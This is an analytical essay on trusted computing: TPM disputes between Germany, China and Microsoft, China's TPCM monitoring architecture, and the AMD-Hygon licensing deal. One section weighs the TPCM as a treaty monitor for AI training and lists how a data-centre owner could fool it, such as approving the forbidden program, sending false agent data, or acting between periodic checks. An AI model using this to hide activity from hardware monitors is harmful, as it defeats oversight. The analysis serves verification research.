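A separate TPM chip only answers commands from software. It has no network connection, and it can't search the computer's memory or stop the main processor. It also doesn't choose which programs may run. The firmware handles secure boot, which works on machines without a TPM. Someone who wanted to read a user's files from abroad would need other software, most obviously the operating system. Windows could already access those files without a TPM, and Microsoft could change Windows through updates.

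A chip with predictable keys could still do harm, for example by letting someone who knew the flaw decrypt a stolen disk. The danger is greater when the TPM is integrated into another chip, which the Trusted Computing Group also allows. In many PCs, the TPM is a program that runs on a security processor inside the main chip. This processor may be able to reach much more of the machine than a passive TPM can, and the buyer then has to trust the maker of the main chip.

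In 2013 nobody produced evidence that the NSA had used any of these methods. Tom's Guide's *Is the National Security Agency using Microsoft's Trusted Computing initiative to spy* found no proof of spying in either the article or the ministry's memo. Rüdiger Weis, a Berlin computer scientist whom Zeit Online cited, called the TPM a dream for the NSA, but he was describing the opportunity it offered. The suspicion was understandable, since Snowden's documents listed Microsoft as the first company to join PRISM, an NSA programme for collecting internet data. However, Microsoft's cooperation with the agency does not show that the chip had a weakness.

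Microsoft's reply, which Redmond Magazine printed at length, dealt mostly with who controls the chip. The company argued that most users accept default settings, so a chip that was off by default would leave them less secure, and it called government policies with that result "ill-advised". It said PC makers could turn off the TPM on machines with Intel-type processors, and customers could buy machines with it turned off. Owners could also reset the chip for another operating system, and Linux could use many of its functions alongside Windows. The Trusted Computing Group added that its specifications had always let users opt in and out.

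These answers are reasonable for a large buyer, such as a ministry that orders thousands of PCs and can require in the contract that the TPM be disabled. But the answers do not fully meet the German demand, because in both Microsoft's account and the draft standard the PC's maker has the power to switch off the chip, and the owner has it only if the maker agrees.

A better reply to the German position, which Microsoft did not make, is that the platform hierarchy may have given PC makers little new power. Whoever supplies the firmware does not need a TPM to stop the machine from starting, and on many PCs the firmware could already clear a TPM 1.2. But German owners did lose a simple way to opt out, since they had been able to leave the older chip off.

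The control objection holds even if everyone acts in good faith. In the example of the revoked boot loader, Microsoft spies on nobody, but a government office still loses the use of its computers because of a decision made elsewhere. This also explains how the BSI could criticise TPM 2.0 and later certify a chip that implements it, since that certification does not settle who should hold the platform password. The chip was an Infineon TPM 2.0, which the BSI certified under the Common Criteria in 2015, according to JikGuard's *German Federal Government Certifies Infineon TPM* (2015).

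### China bars Windows 8

On 16 May 2014 China's Central Government Procurement Center, which handles purchases for central state bodies, posted a notice about energy-saving products. The Georgia Straight's *Homeless in Vancouver* translates the notice's fifth item as "All computer products are not allowed to install Windows 8 operating system." The rule covered desktops, laptops and tablets for central government offices, but did not apply to businesses or private users. Microsoft told SHINE (*Windows 8 banned from government PCs*) that it could still sell Windows 7 to the government.

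The centre gave no reason for the ban, as Associated Press' *China rules out Windows 8 for government computers* (2014) notes, and repeated calls from reporters for South China Morning Post's *China announces ban on Microsoft's Windows 8* went unanswered. The notice came three days before US prosecutors announced spying charges against five Chinese army officers on 19 May, though many commentators linked the ban to those charges.

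Xinhua, the state news agency, linked the ban to Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in April. According to The Georgia Straight, about half of China's computer users still had XP in January, and Xinhua presented the ban as a way to avoid depending on a foreign company's timetable again. TechRadar's *Chinese government bans Windows 8* also cites Xinhua as linking the ban to security after the end of support. That concern does not explain why the government rejected Windows 8 but accepted Windows 7, which Microsoft would stop supporting sooner.

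An unnamed staff member at the procurement centre told the South China Morning Post that the centre banned Windows 8 because of its price. The staff member said that negotiations with Microsoft had failed and that the centre had made its decision weeks before the spying charges. If that is true, the ban may have been partly a bargaining tactic. This account is the only explanation from inside the office that issued the notice, but it comes from one person.

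Ni Guangnan, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, made the most specific security argument. He told Xinhua (2014) that Windows 8 had built-in antivirus software that frequently scanned the computer, so government users risked being monitored. CCAS's *Windows 8 banned*, a summary from an Indian think tank, relays a longer version of his case. In it, Ni cited Snowden's evidence that US technology companies had helped the NSA, compared Windows 8 with Windows Vista, and said Russia and Germany were promoting their own operating systems.

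Ni's argument does distinguish Windows 8 from Windows 7, which had a more limited built-in scanner. Antivirus programs have to read files, and many send suspicious samples to their makers. But a company that writes the whole operating system does not need a scanner to read files, and Ni offered no evidence that Microsoft was misusing this one. Fang Binxing, an architect of China's internet censorship system, argued more consistently that moving to Windows 7 or Windows 8 would be no safer than keeping XP, since any of them would leave Microsoft in control of the computer's security. His solution was a Chinese operating system, which a ban on one version of Windows would not provide. The existing Chinese systems had few users, and the company behind the best known of them, Red Flag Linux, had closed that February.

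None of the officials and academicians quoted in these reports mentioned the TPM. The connection comes from outside commentary such as Wolf Street's *China Bans Windows 8 From Government Computers After Leaked Warning By Germany* (2014), a blog post that presents the ban as following the German affair of the previous summer. The order of events is right, but it does not show that one caused the other. Ni mentioned Germany only as a country that was developing its own software. Chinese officials may have discussed the TPM in private or in specialist publications, and the decision to spare Windows 7, which predated TPM 2.0, would fit a concern about the TPM. That decision fits the price dispute and Ni's antivirus argument equally well.

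The government also hardly needed a Windows ban to keep out foreign TPMs. Windows 8 ran on PCs without a TPM, and Chinese law already prohibited the sale of unapproved chips. The ban could at most add the exclusion of an operating system designed to take control of the TPM. Later that month the government announced a security review for important information technology, which gave it a broader way to exclude foreign products.

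### The vote of 2015

The Trusted Computing Group (2015) announced the approval of TPM 2.0 as ISO/IEC 11889:2015 on 29 June 2015 and named 23 countries that had voted for it. They included China, the United States, Russia, Japan, France and the United Kingdom, but not Germany. The announcement lists only the countries that approved, so it is unclear from it whether Germany voted against the standard or abstained. A vote against would match the German comments of October 2014, but those came at an earlier stage of the process.

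Less is known about the first edition, which made TPM 1.2 an international standard in 2009. The Trusted Computing Group (2009) celebrated its adoption but gave no comparable list of votes, and China's position is not established. The evidence therefore doesn't show that China changed its mind between the two editions, although the products had changed in a way that suited it.

China and Germany wanted different things from the standard. In its comments, Germany asked that owners control the chip and that anyone who buys a compliant chip know what it does. It did not ask for German algorithms. Germany saw the freedom to vary the chip's functions as a weakness, but that freedom made the standard usable for Chinese chipmakers. A standard that guaranteed the same functions everywhere might have required RSA and SHA-256 in every chip, while the flexible one had room for SM2 and SM3.

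The Trusted Computing Group had worked for this support. Its Greater China forum had discussed standards with Chinese companies and academics since 2009, and after the vote the group held a joint summit with China's national committee for security standards. The agenda included a talk on using the Chinese algorithms in TPM 2.0.

China's approval of the standard did not oblige it to admit foreign chips. An ISO vote does not bind a country's procurement offices or its cryptography regulator, and China's 1999 licensing rules remained in force. TPM 2.0 let Chinese users use Chinese algorithms, but it did not solve the problem of control that Germany had raised. Even when a PC's chip was Chinese and signed with SM2, a foreign PC maker could still write the firmware and hold the platform password.

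### A Chinese edition of Windows and a new draft standard

Microsoft responded to both countries' concerns by making its products more customisable. In *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015), Microsoft promised that Windows 10's hardware requirements would let organisations tailor their use of TPM 2.0. It did not name China there, but later in 2015 it announced a joint venture with China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence and electronics company, to adapt Windows 10 for Chinese government offices.

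Microsoft presented the result, Windows 10 China Government Edition, in May 2017. It omitted features that officials did not need, such as the online storage service OneDrive. It also let the government manage updates, control the usage data that Windows collects, and use its own encryption algorithms. These changes addressed Ni's worry about data leaving the machine better than they addressed Fang's, because Microsoft still wrote the operating system. As in TPM 2.0, the concession on algorithms let China put its own cryptography into a product whose basic design remained American.

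Germany obtained a more modest concession. ISO/IEC (2009) stayed available through 2025, although the 2015 edition had revised it. The stated purpose was to give users time to adapt the new standard to their own security and privacy aims. This is close to what the German national body had requested, though ISO/IEC does not mention Germany in this context.

A third edition of the standard is now being prepared. The Trusted Computing Group had intended to submit it near the end of 2020, but ISO/IEC did not register part 1 as a draft international standard until 21 July 2026. The other three parts are also under revision. DIN, the German standards institute, lists 29 May 2026 as the project's start date. Countries vote on a draft at this stage, so China and Germany will both have to take a position again. Like the 2015 edition, the draft excludes any specific level of assurance from its scope,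 so buyers who want the guarantees Germany asked for in 2014 will still have to find them in other documents.

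## 2014 to 2026: Trusted Computing 3.0 and a second system that watches the first

TPM 2.0 gave Chinese users a choice of algorithms, but it still relied on start-up code on the main processor for the first measurement. Shen Changxiang, a computer security specialist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, has campaigned instead for Trusted Computing 3.0, an architecture in which a second, smaller computer inside the machine starts first, checks the main one, controls whether it may run and then keeps monitoring it. Chinese standards call the core of this second computer the Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM).

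### The case against a passive chip

Shen objects that a TPM only responds when the host calls it, so it cannot check the measurements it receives or act on a bad one. Weinhold also describes TPMs as passive devices. In *基于 TEE 的主动可信 TPM/TCM 设计与实现*, Dong, Ding and colleagues (2020) make the same objection to the TCM, which copied this part of the TPM's design. An early proposal, *A Novel Design of Trusted Platform Control Module*, moved the start of measurement from the BIOS, the firmware that boots a PC, to the security chip, which would start before the processor.

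*The Strategy of TC 3.0* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) places this idea in a three-stage history. Trusted Computing 1.0 sought reliability through fault-finding and backup systems. Trusted Computing 2.0 is the approach of the TPM. (The name is unrelated to TPM 2.0, and both generations of the chip belong to this stage.) In Trusted Computing 3.0, protection runs in parallel with computing, which the paper compares to an immune system that can tell "self" from "non-self". Shen and colleagues devised this numbering, which presents the Chinese architecture as the successor to the American one.

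Shen is right about the TPM, but a PC with a TPM may have other defences. Secure boot, for example, can block altered software without using the TPM. Active monitors have also been developed outside China. Google's Titan chip checks a server's firmware before the main processor runs, and in 2004 American researchers built a plug-in card that inspected the memory of a running operating system. China went further by combining startup checks with monitoring of the running system and writing both into national standards.

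In practice, a TPCM mostly compares hashes with a list of approved ones. This stops a malicious program that nobody has seen before, because its hash is not on the list. It does not stop an intruder who exploits a flaw in an approved program without changing the program's code. *TC Assurance Architecture for Cybersecurity Infrastructure Based on Active Defense* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2016) therefore overstates the protection when it says that information systems can become immune to known and unknown threats.

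### An alliance and its standards

The Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance, named after Beijing's technology district, was founded in 2014 to turn the architecture into products. By 2016 it had more than 180 members and 13 professional committees. Shen and colleagues reported early uses in the national power grid's dispatch system and in "CCTV" systems. They spell out "CCTV" in English as closed-circuit television, but it more likely means the state broadcaster, China Central Television.

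The State Administration for Market Regulation then issued two recommended national standards. *GB/T 38638-2020* sets out the architecture. It requires the TPCM to be the first component that runs, to measure the BIOS and the operating system without being prompted, and to act on the results. *GB/T 40650-2021* specifies the module itself and took effect on 1 May 2022. Its drafters included Alibaba, the server maker Inspur and the processor designer Zhaoxin. The architecture standard lets a TPCM use either a TCM or a TPM for its cryptography, so even here China did not formally exclude the foreign specification.

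Besides standards, Zhang and colleagues had asked the government to pay in full for replacing foreign technology in the core systems of the party, the government and the armed forces. They also wanted any cooperation with foreign IT companies to pass an inspection under China's own rules, so that commercial interests alone would not decide it.

### How the second system starts and checks the first

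The standards divide a machine into a computing component, which does the user's work, and a protection component, which contains the TPCM. The protection component can access all of the computing component's resources, but the computing component can interact with the protection component only by sending messages over a secure channel.

The most detailed public description of the start-up sequence is Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance's *Technical Specification for TPCM Based on BMC* (2025). It applies to servers, which normally have a baseboard management controller (BMC). This is a small computer on the main board with its own processor and power supply, through which administrators can monitor and restart the server from a distance. It normally receives power before anything else does, so it is a natural home for a TPCM. The sequence runs as follows:

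1. The TPCM's own firmware starts on a separate core of the controller chip. It then measures and starts the controller's boot program, its operating system and the Trusted Software Base.
2. The protection component measures the BIOS while the main processor is still waiting.
3. If the BIOS passes, the main processor starts and runs it.
4. The BIOS helps the TPCM check the boot loader, the boot loader helps it check the kernel, and so on up to the applications.
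5. Once the operating system is running, the TPCM continues to check selected code and data.

The second step requires control over the board's wiring. *TPCM authentication trusted starting method and device based on X86 platform*, a Chinese patent application, describes a switch that first connects the flash chip holding the BIOS to the TPCM. The board powers the main processor and moves the switch only afterward. The TPCM can therefore read the firmware without relying on the host to supply it, which an ordinary TPM or TCM can't do.

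The Trusted Software Base is the part of the protection component that interprets the rules and decides whether something has passed. The TCM computes hashes and keeps keys, while the TPCM collects the evidence and carries out the decisions. The alliance defines the root of trust as all three together, so users must trust considerably more software without proof than the TPM's design requires.

The protection component uses small programs called agents, which run inside the BIOS, the boot loader and the operating system. A management centre, normally elsewhere on the network, creates the rules and the list of approved hashes and sends them to each machine. It also determines whether a machine is healthy enough to join the network.

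In the earlier example, the altered boot loader's measurement was 52 instead of the original's 17. A TPM would add 52 to its register and let the machine start, leaving a remote verifier to detect the wrong final value. A TPCM has 17 on its list, so it returns a failure code for 52 and can keep the machine from starting.

A TPCM can also report to outsiders. *Design and implementation of trusted network connection based on trusted root* (Xia, 2021) describes a version that measures the running system and signs the results, so two machines can check each other before they connect. Xia works for Huatech (HTTC), a Beijing company that helped draft the TPCM standard and the alliance's server specification.

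### Where manufacturers have put the TPCM

openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module* documents an implementation for openEuler, a version of Linux that Huawei started. It supports one server, Huawei's TaiShan 200 model 2280, with one type of management controller card. The boot loader has built-in support for measurement, but other companies supply the rest of the software. HTTC provides the agent that sends data to the TPCM while the system runs, and a third-party vendor provides the management centre.

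Huawei's later servers, which use its Kunpeng processors, build the TPCM into the management controller chip. According to Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0*, this closes a gap of hundreds of milliseconds between when the controller starts and when the main processor starts, during which an attacker might tamper with the machine. A separate TCM chip provides the Chinese algorithms. If the TPCM finds a violation, it can stop a process, block a kernel module, disable a processor core or force the server to restart.

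Huawei's *Kunpeng Trusted Computing Architecture* describes the hardware as a single framework that can support the TPM, the TCM or the TPCM. Huawei can therefore sell the same server design to customers who must follow different rules. Huawei also says that the TPCM occupies no expansion slot, and that it adds no hardware cost because every server needs a management controller anyway.

Other designers have moved the TPCM into the main processor. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TeTPCM*, argue that the need to modify hardware has greatly limited the use of trusted computing. Their version runs in the isolated execution environment of a processor from Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. chench00, in *Support Trusted computing(TC) feature for hygon CPU*, lists a TPM 2.0, a TCM 2.0, a TPCM and a private module for monitoring memory inside a single processor from Hygon, a Chinese maker of server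 processors.

*Dual system trusted terminal computing architecture based on TPCM RoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Shen co-wrote, returns to a separate chip, this time for terminals. In this design, the TPCM and the parts it has to check receive power first. The chip measures the environment in which the processor will run, controls the processor's power and supervises the set-up of devices. Huang and Zhang Jianbiao, another co-author, also head the list of people who drafted GB/T 40650-2021.

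The newest variant puts the TPCM into a solid-state drive. *Research and implementation of key technologies of TPCM based on secure SSD* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that combines the drive's security controller with authentication software that checks the main board, BIOS, peripherals and IP address. The paper presents this design as cheaper and easier to install than a TPCM card. However, an ordinary drive cannot control the processor's power supply, so this version seems further from Shen's original idea.

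| Implementation | Location of the TPCM | Separation from the main processor |
|---|---|---|
| openEuler on TaiShan 200 | Management controller card | Separate hardware |
| Huawei Kunpeng | Dedicated core of the management controller chip | Separate chip, shared with server management |
| Li and colleagues | Isolated environment of a Phytium processor | Same chip |
| Hygon, as listed by chench00 | Module inside the processor | Same chip |
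| Huang and colleagues | Root-of-trust chip in a terminal | Separate chip that controls the processor's power |
| Liu and colleagues | Controller of a solid-state drive | Separate device |

Designers have a cost incentive to build the TPCM into the main processor, but there it depends on the chip it is supposed to check. A hidden circuit or a serious design flaw in that chip could defeat both systems. A separate TPCM only partly solves this problem, because it can read the BIOS from a flash chip but can't inspect the circuits of the processor that will run the BIOS. On a board with an American processor, the TPCM would limit what foreign firmware could do, but users would still have to trust the processor's maker.

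### How far the monitor depends on the host

The TPCM is most independent at the second step, when it reads the BIOS directly. After that, it relies on agents on the host, which collect the key measurement data and send it to the protection component, according to the alliance's specification. In the sample interface, the boot loader sends the version number of the next piece of software and a hash of that software computed by the host, and the TPCM returns 0 for success or 1 for failure.

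This arrangement is reasonable during start-up because it works like measured boot with a better-protected first link. It is weaker once the system is running, because an intruder may have taken over the kernel since the last check. The Trusted Software Base checks the agent in the operating system for alterations by measuring it, but even an unaltered agent relies on the kernel for the data it sends.

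Xian Thermal Power Research Institute's *Dynamic measurement method and system for TPCM double system of memory zero-copy* (2026), a patent application, describes how the TPCM inspects a program in current designs. The host copies the program's memory into a buffer and passes the buffer to the TPCM. Copying takes processor time and memory bandwidth, and the delay may let a brief attack go unnoticed. A compromised host can also put a clean copy in the buffer.

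The institute proposes that the host send only a list of addresses, and that the TPCM read the memory at those addresses itself. Operating systems divide memory into pages of 4,096 bytes, so a 1 MB program fills 256 pages. At 8 bytes per address, the list is about 2 KB, or 1/512 of the program's size. The TPCM still has to read and hash the whole megabyte, so this mainly reduces the host's work.

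According to the application, this method bypasses an operating system that may have been tampered with, but it does so only partly, because the host still looks up the addresses. A compromised kernel could leave a clean copy of the program in one place, run an altered version in another, and send the addresses of the clean copy. To prevent this, the TPCM would have to find the kernel's address tables by itself and check those too.

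The application also proposes a mild response to small deviations from the reference value and a stronger one to large deviations. This makes little sense for a cryptographic hash, because changing a single bit of the program produces a completely different value.

Hygon has published the code for a similar feature, its private monitoring module, which is separate from its TPCM. Hygon engineer niuyongwen explains that the security processor watches chosen areas of memory, raises an alarm when one changes and keeps a record for later audit or attestation. *crypto*, chench00's contribution to the openEuler kernel, uses the module to guard two tables in which the kernel looks up the routine to run when a program makes a request or a device needs attention. Intruders often alter such tables to intercept everything that passes through them.

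In this code the host kernel finds the tables, computes their SM3 hashes and gives these to the security processor as the expected values. If an intruder has already changed a table, the changed version becomes the reference. The kernel also keeps the authorisation code for stopping a check, so an intruder with full control of the kernel might find and use it. By default, an alarm produces a warning in the system log. If the processor doesn't support the feature, the machine starts without the guard. *Fix the issue of TDM support detection failure on Hygon platforms* (xiongmengbiao, 2025) adds that the kernel should also treat the feature as unsupported when the security processor's firmware has not been loaded. These choices are sensible for a general-purpose server, where halting the machine on a false alarm could do more harm than missing a real one, but they would be poor for a monitor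 that had to work against the machine's owner.

### What the monitor cannot see

A hash is useful only for things that should stay the same. The patent application from the Xi'an institute lists program code, read-only data and kernel tables as typical targets. Most of a computer's memory holds working data that changes constantly, so no list of approved hashes can cover it.

CSV, Hygon's technology for isolating virtual machines, hides more by encrypting their memory. xiongmengbiao (2024) notes in *Support Hygon TKM (Trusted Key Management) running on CSV virtual machine* that the host can't directly read such a machine's data. According to openEuler, isolation hardware in the third version of CSV blocks every outside attempt to read or write the virtual machine's private memory. A TPCM on the management controller could then check the software around the virtual machine, but it would learn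 little about what was running inside.

One solution is to run the monitor inside the environment it monitors. *Scheme of Runtime Monitoring in Confidential Computing with Dynamic Integrity Measurement* does this on servers with CSV or SEV, the related technology from the American company AMD. The monitor records the order in which a program executes its instructions and how data moves through it, then reports to a remote verifier. This can catch an intruder who misuses approved code, which a simple hash of the code would miss. The prototype reduced performance by about 16%. Running inside the environment also makes the monitor much less independent.

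Caches cause a smaller problem. A processor keeps recently used data in its own fast memory, so main memory may hold an outdated version, but on most servers a device that reads memory over the usual expansion bus gets the current version automatically. The operating system is a more serious concern because it normally programs the hardware that decides which memory each device may reach. Unless the manufacturer exempts the TPCM from this control, a hostile kernel could block the TPCM's memory reads or redirect them to the wrong addresses.

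Periodic checks can also miss brief changes. Suppose a TPCM checks a kernel table once a minute, and an intruder alters the table for three seconds at a random moment. The chance of detection is 3/60, or 5%. After 14 such intrusions, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. But if the host has to prepare the data for each check, the intruder knows when a check is coming and can restore the table first. Long-running activity, such as training a large AI model for several weeks, would be much harder to hide between checks.

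There is little published data on the overhead. Huawei says its design does not use the main system's computing resources, but gives no figures for the load from the host agent. The institute in Xi'an claims its method raises measurement efficiency by more than 80%, which suggests that copying is a real burden in existing systems.

### Patches, errors and independent tests

A TPCM has the powers that some critics wrongly attributed to the TPM in 2013. It can read the host's memory and stop the host, and it takes instructions from elsewhere on the network. Whoever controls its firmware therefore controls the machine. Huawei designs its own main processor, management controller and TPCM firmware, so a customer has to trust Huawei for both systems even though they run on separate chips.

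Management controllers are also attractive targets, because administrators reach them over a network and they run beneath the operating system. Huawei keeps the TPCM on its own core and separates the management network from the one that carries users' traffic. A flaw in the TPCM's firmware would still need a patch, and the company that signs the patch could change what the TPCM reports. The alliance allows the protection component to restart separately from the rest of the server, but requires it to measure itself again when it does. The host is unmonitored if it keeps running during that restart.

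Every legitimate update to the BIOS or kernel changes its hash. The management centre has to send the new reference value before the machine restarts, or the TPCM may block it from starting. Germany's BSI worried about machines being disabled by mistake, and that risk is greater when a second system can keep the first one switched off.

There is little independent evidence that the TPCM is secure. Huawei reports that its product has a certificate at the "enhanced" level of the Trusted Computing 3.0 scheme, but its description doesn't name a laboratory or firmware version, or list the attacks tried. GB/T 40650-2021 has a chapter on how to confirm that a module meets its requirements, including those for interfaces, storage and physical protection. Such tests can show that a product has the required functions, but they are a poor substitute for skilled outsiders trying to break it. In 2017,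 for example, researchers led by a Czech university found that Infineon security chips, including TPMs, had been generating weak RSA keys for years despite being certified. Most published work on the TPCM comes from people who design, standardise or sell it, and public reports of outside teams attacking a commercial TPCM are hard to find.

### A precedent for monitoring AI hardware

A separate device that can inspect a server and halt it is an established product category in China. Several companies have built one, national standards describe it, and Huawei builds it into a component that servers already have. Negotiators who wanted an independent monitor in AI data centres would not have to argue that one is possible or affordable.

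They would have to extend it to AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computation in training a model and have their own memory and firmware. Huawei's list of measured components includes the management controller, BIOS, main processor, operating system and virtual machines, but not accelerators. Even then, approved hashes could show that a data centre was running a known training program, but not how large the model was or what data it was learning from.

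The harder problem is that the machine's owner controls the TPCM. The management centre decides which software is acceptable, and the owner, or a government with authority over the owner, decides what the management centre does. Shen and colleagues did consider parties with different interests. In their cloud computing design, a trusted third party monitors the provider on behalf of its users, and they suggest a government supervision department or a certification centre for this role. That works when the provider and its users answer to the same government, but not between two rival states.

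Under a treaty, the owner would also be the party being inspected. A company or ministry that wanted to hide a training run could add the forbidden program to the list of approved software, supply an agent that sends false data, or tamper with the wiring. GB/T 40650-2021 also defines a disabled state, in which the TPCM accepts only queries and the command to turn it back on. An owner needs that option for maintenance, but a foreign verifier would need proof of every period the TPCM had spent disabled.

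Giving the rival control of the management centre would solve this problem but create a worse one, because the rival could then read model weights and military data from the server's memory and shut down a data centre during a crisis. China has spent two decades denying foreigners much smaller powers over its computers, and the United States would hardly accept a Chinese-run monitor on these terms either. A treaty monitor would probably have to be limited to signing reports on an agreed list of facts, with no power to halt the host and little access to its memory. It would then be more like the passive chip that Shen set out to replace, unless each government had its own root of trust in the same machine.

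The early steps of the start-up sequence would be least affected by this reduction. A circuit can let a monitor read the firmware before the main processor is powered on. It needs no help from the host's software and is simple enough for engineers from both countries to inspect. Checks on a running system are more useful to a verifier, since a prohibited training run could begin long after start-up, but they rely more on the owner's cooperation than any other part of the Chinese design.

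## 2016 to 2020: how AMD's processor design was licensed to Hygon

A TPCM can check the firmware that a foreign processor runs, but not the processor's own circuits. Replacing the processor was harder, because most servers and PCs ran software written for x86, the set of basic instructions that Intel's chips carry out. Apart from Intel, only its American rival AMD and the much smaller VIA made x86 processors in significant numbers. In February 2016 AMD agreed to license Zen, its new processor design, to a Chinese partner, which sold the resulting chips under the name Hygon.

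AMD needed the money, having lost $498 million in 2016. AMD's *10-K*, its annual report to US regulators, for 2018 gives the licence fee as about $293 million, payable over several years as the project reached agreed milestones. AMD would also receive royalties on sales. It recorded $88 million of the fee in 2016, $52 million in 2017 and $60 million in 2019, a total of $200 million. A separate development agreement, signed in March 2017, earned AMD $86 million in 2018 and provided for further royalties.

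### Two joint ventures

AMD's partner was Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment, or THATIC, which later took the Hygon name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), a US export-control rule, states that the supercomputer maker Sugon was THATIC's majority owner. Hygon's 2022 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange confirms that an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences controls Sugon.

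AMD and THATIC set up two companies in Chengdu. *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU* (Cutress and Wilson, 2020), a review for the website AnandTech, gives the ownership shares and the division of work.

| Company | AMD's share | THATIC's share | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC) | 51% | 49% | Held the licensed design, decided on changes and ordered the chips |
| Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design (Hygon) | 30% | 70% | Requested changes, packaged the chips and sold them |

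Cutress and Wilson also write that AMD owned at least 51% of THATIC. They probably confused it with HMC, since AMD describes THATIC as a third party.

A chip reached a Chinese customer in several steps:

1. AMD licensed a processor core and a suggested chip layout to HMC.
2. HMC showed Hygon the floorplan, a map of where each block sits on the chip, but not the detailed description of the logic inside the blocks.
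3. Hygon proposed changes, and AMD engineers at HMC accepted or rejected them.
4. HMC ordered the chips from GlobalFoundries, the contract manufacturer that also made AMD's own processors.
5. HMC sold the bare chips to Hygon, which packaged them in China and sold them there.

The deal needed this roundabout structure because of how x86 is licensed. Intel holds patents on x86, while AMD developed the 64-bit version that both now use, so each depends on the other's rights. AMD could not simply hand Intel's rights to a Chinese company. Cutress and Wilson do not quote the agreements between the two firms, but AMD's 51% share probably allowed HMC to use the design and order chips under AMD's own rights. The deal did not give Hygon a general x86 licence, and Hygon did not need one because it bought finished chips from HMC.

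THATIC's 70% stake in the second venture was also politically useful, because it let the partners describe the product as Chinese, which helped with customers who preferred domestic suppliers. *How a Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the 'Keys to the Kingdom'* (O'Keeffe and Spegele, 2019), a Wall Street Journal investigation, adds that some current and former US officials thought AMD had chosen the structure to get around regulators. AMD replied that it had chosen the structure for commercial and technical reasons and had meant it to comply with the rules.

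AMD owned a majority of HMC but had limited power over it. THATIC financed both ventures, and AMD told its shareholders that it could not direct their manufacturing, sales or product development on its own. A former Sugon manager chaired the board of the venture in which AMD held 30% and took part in major decisions at both. AMD's main power was that its engineers could veto changes to the design.

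### What was different about the chips

Linux developers found little difference between Hygon's first processors and AMD's EPYC server chips apart from the identifiers that software uses to recognise a processor. That similarity is enough to run an operating system, but little can be inferred from it about how fast each instruction runs. Cutress and Wilson measured instruction speeds on an eight-core desktop chip and on a server with two 32-core chips. The caches were the same size as Zen's, and ordinary integer arithmetic ran at about the same speed, but many vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, were slower.

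| Vector operation | AMD EPYC, per clock cycle | Hygon, per clock cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract | 2 | 1 |
| Approximate reciprocal | 1 | 0.5 |
| Minimum or maximum | 3 | 2 |
| Logical operations (AND, OR, XOR) | 4 | 2 |
| Move data | 4 | 2 |

Floating-point division and square roots were also slower, because the Hygon chip could not overlap one such calculation with the next. The newer AVX and AVX2 vector instructions did not work, although the chips listed them as supported; Cutress and Wilson suspected a firmware bug. In their benchmarks, the eight-core chip mostly performed between AMD's six-core Ryzen 5 1600X and its fastest eight-core chip of the same generation, but the 64-core server was often slower than that single eight-core chip. These were old engineering samples, and the server used only half of its memory channels, so the benchmarks may understate the performance of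 the chips customers received. The instruction counts are better evidence that the design changed.

AMD would not say what had changed or why. Cutress and Wilson infer that AMD slowed the instructions to satisfy US export rules, which limit a processor's computing power. Their explanation fits AMD's later statement that the technology was slower than other processors on the market, but it remains a guess.

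AMD's memory encryption for virtual machines, SEV, normally uses RSA, elliptic-curve signatures, SHA and AES. Hygon's version used the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4 instead, and its chips lacked Zen's instructions for speeding up AES. O'Keeffe and Spegele report that AMD removed its encryption technology before the transfer because exporting it would have required a licence. China's regulator wanted Chinese algorithms in approved products anyway.

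The random number generator raised a more worrying possibility, since a weak one makes keys guessable. The RDRAND instruction supplies random numbers to programs, and RDSEED supplies starting values for software generators. For 64-bit values, RDRAND took 2,365 clock cycles on AMD's desktop Zen and 1,520 on the Hygon server chip, while RDSEED took 2,365 on the Zen and 27,100 on the Hygon. Cutress and Wilson concluded that the faster RDRAND produced poorer random numbers, but their timings cannot support this, because speed does not show whether a generator's output is predictable. They report no statistical tests of the output. They also found the slow RDSEED on some of AMD's own Ryzen chips, so it is weak evidence of tampering by either side.

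### The export-control dispute

In a *Wall Street Journal* investigation published on 27 June 2019, O'Keeffe and Spegele wrote that Pentagon officials had started looking for ways to undo the deal soon after learning how the partners were presenting it in China. The officials repeatedly asked AMD to submit the deal to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. AMD refused, arguing that the committee had no authority over this kind of joint venture, and the Treasury, which chairs the committee, eventually agreed. In June 2017 the Commerce Department wrote to AMD that it suspected a breach of export controls. AMD replied that it was following the rules.

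AMD responded to the article the same day with a statement, which Tom's Hardware reprinted in full in *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*. AMD said it had briefed the Defense and Commerce Departments and other agencies starting in 2015 and had "received no objections whatsoever" to the ventures or the transfer. It also said that Commerce had told it before the transfer that the technology was not restricted. The *Journal* stood by its reporting, according to Fortune (2019).

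The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because AMD's statement mostly concerns what agencies told it before the ventures existed, while most of the events in the article came later. Commerce could have cleared the technology in 2015 and then had doubts in 2017. They do conflict over the Pentagon, because O'Keeffe and Spegele date its first efforts to shortly before AMD announced the deal. Neither Commerce's clearance nor its 2017 letter is public, so this conflict is hard to resolve.

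By then the US government had acted on other grounds. On 24 June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security added Sugon, THATIC, HMC and Hygon to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology, and the Bureau would presume that any application should be refused. In the rule, the Bureau wrote that Sugon was helping to lead China's development of exascale supercomputers, which perform a billion billion calculations per second, and had publicly acknowledged military customers. It listed the other three because of their links to Sugon. In the rule, it did not accuse AMD of breaking the law or mention the chips' cryptography or security processor.

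A few weeks before the Entity List listing, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told Tom's Hardware at the Computex trade show that AMD was not licensing any more designs to the venture. The Chinese side would therefore not have received Zen 2, the next generation, even without the listing.

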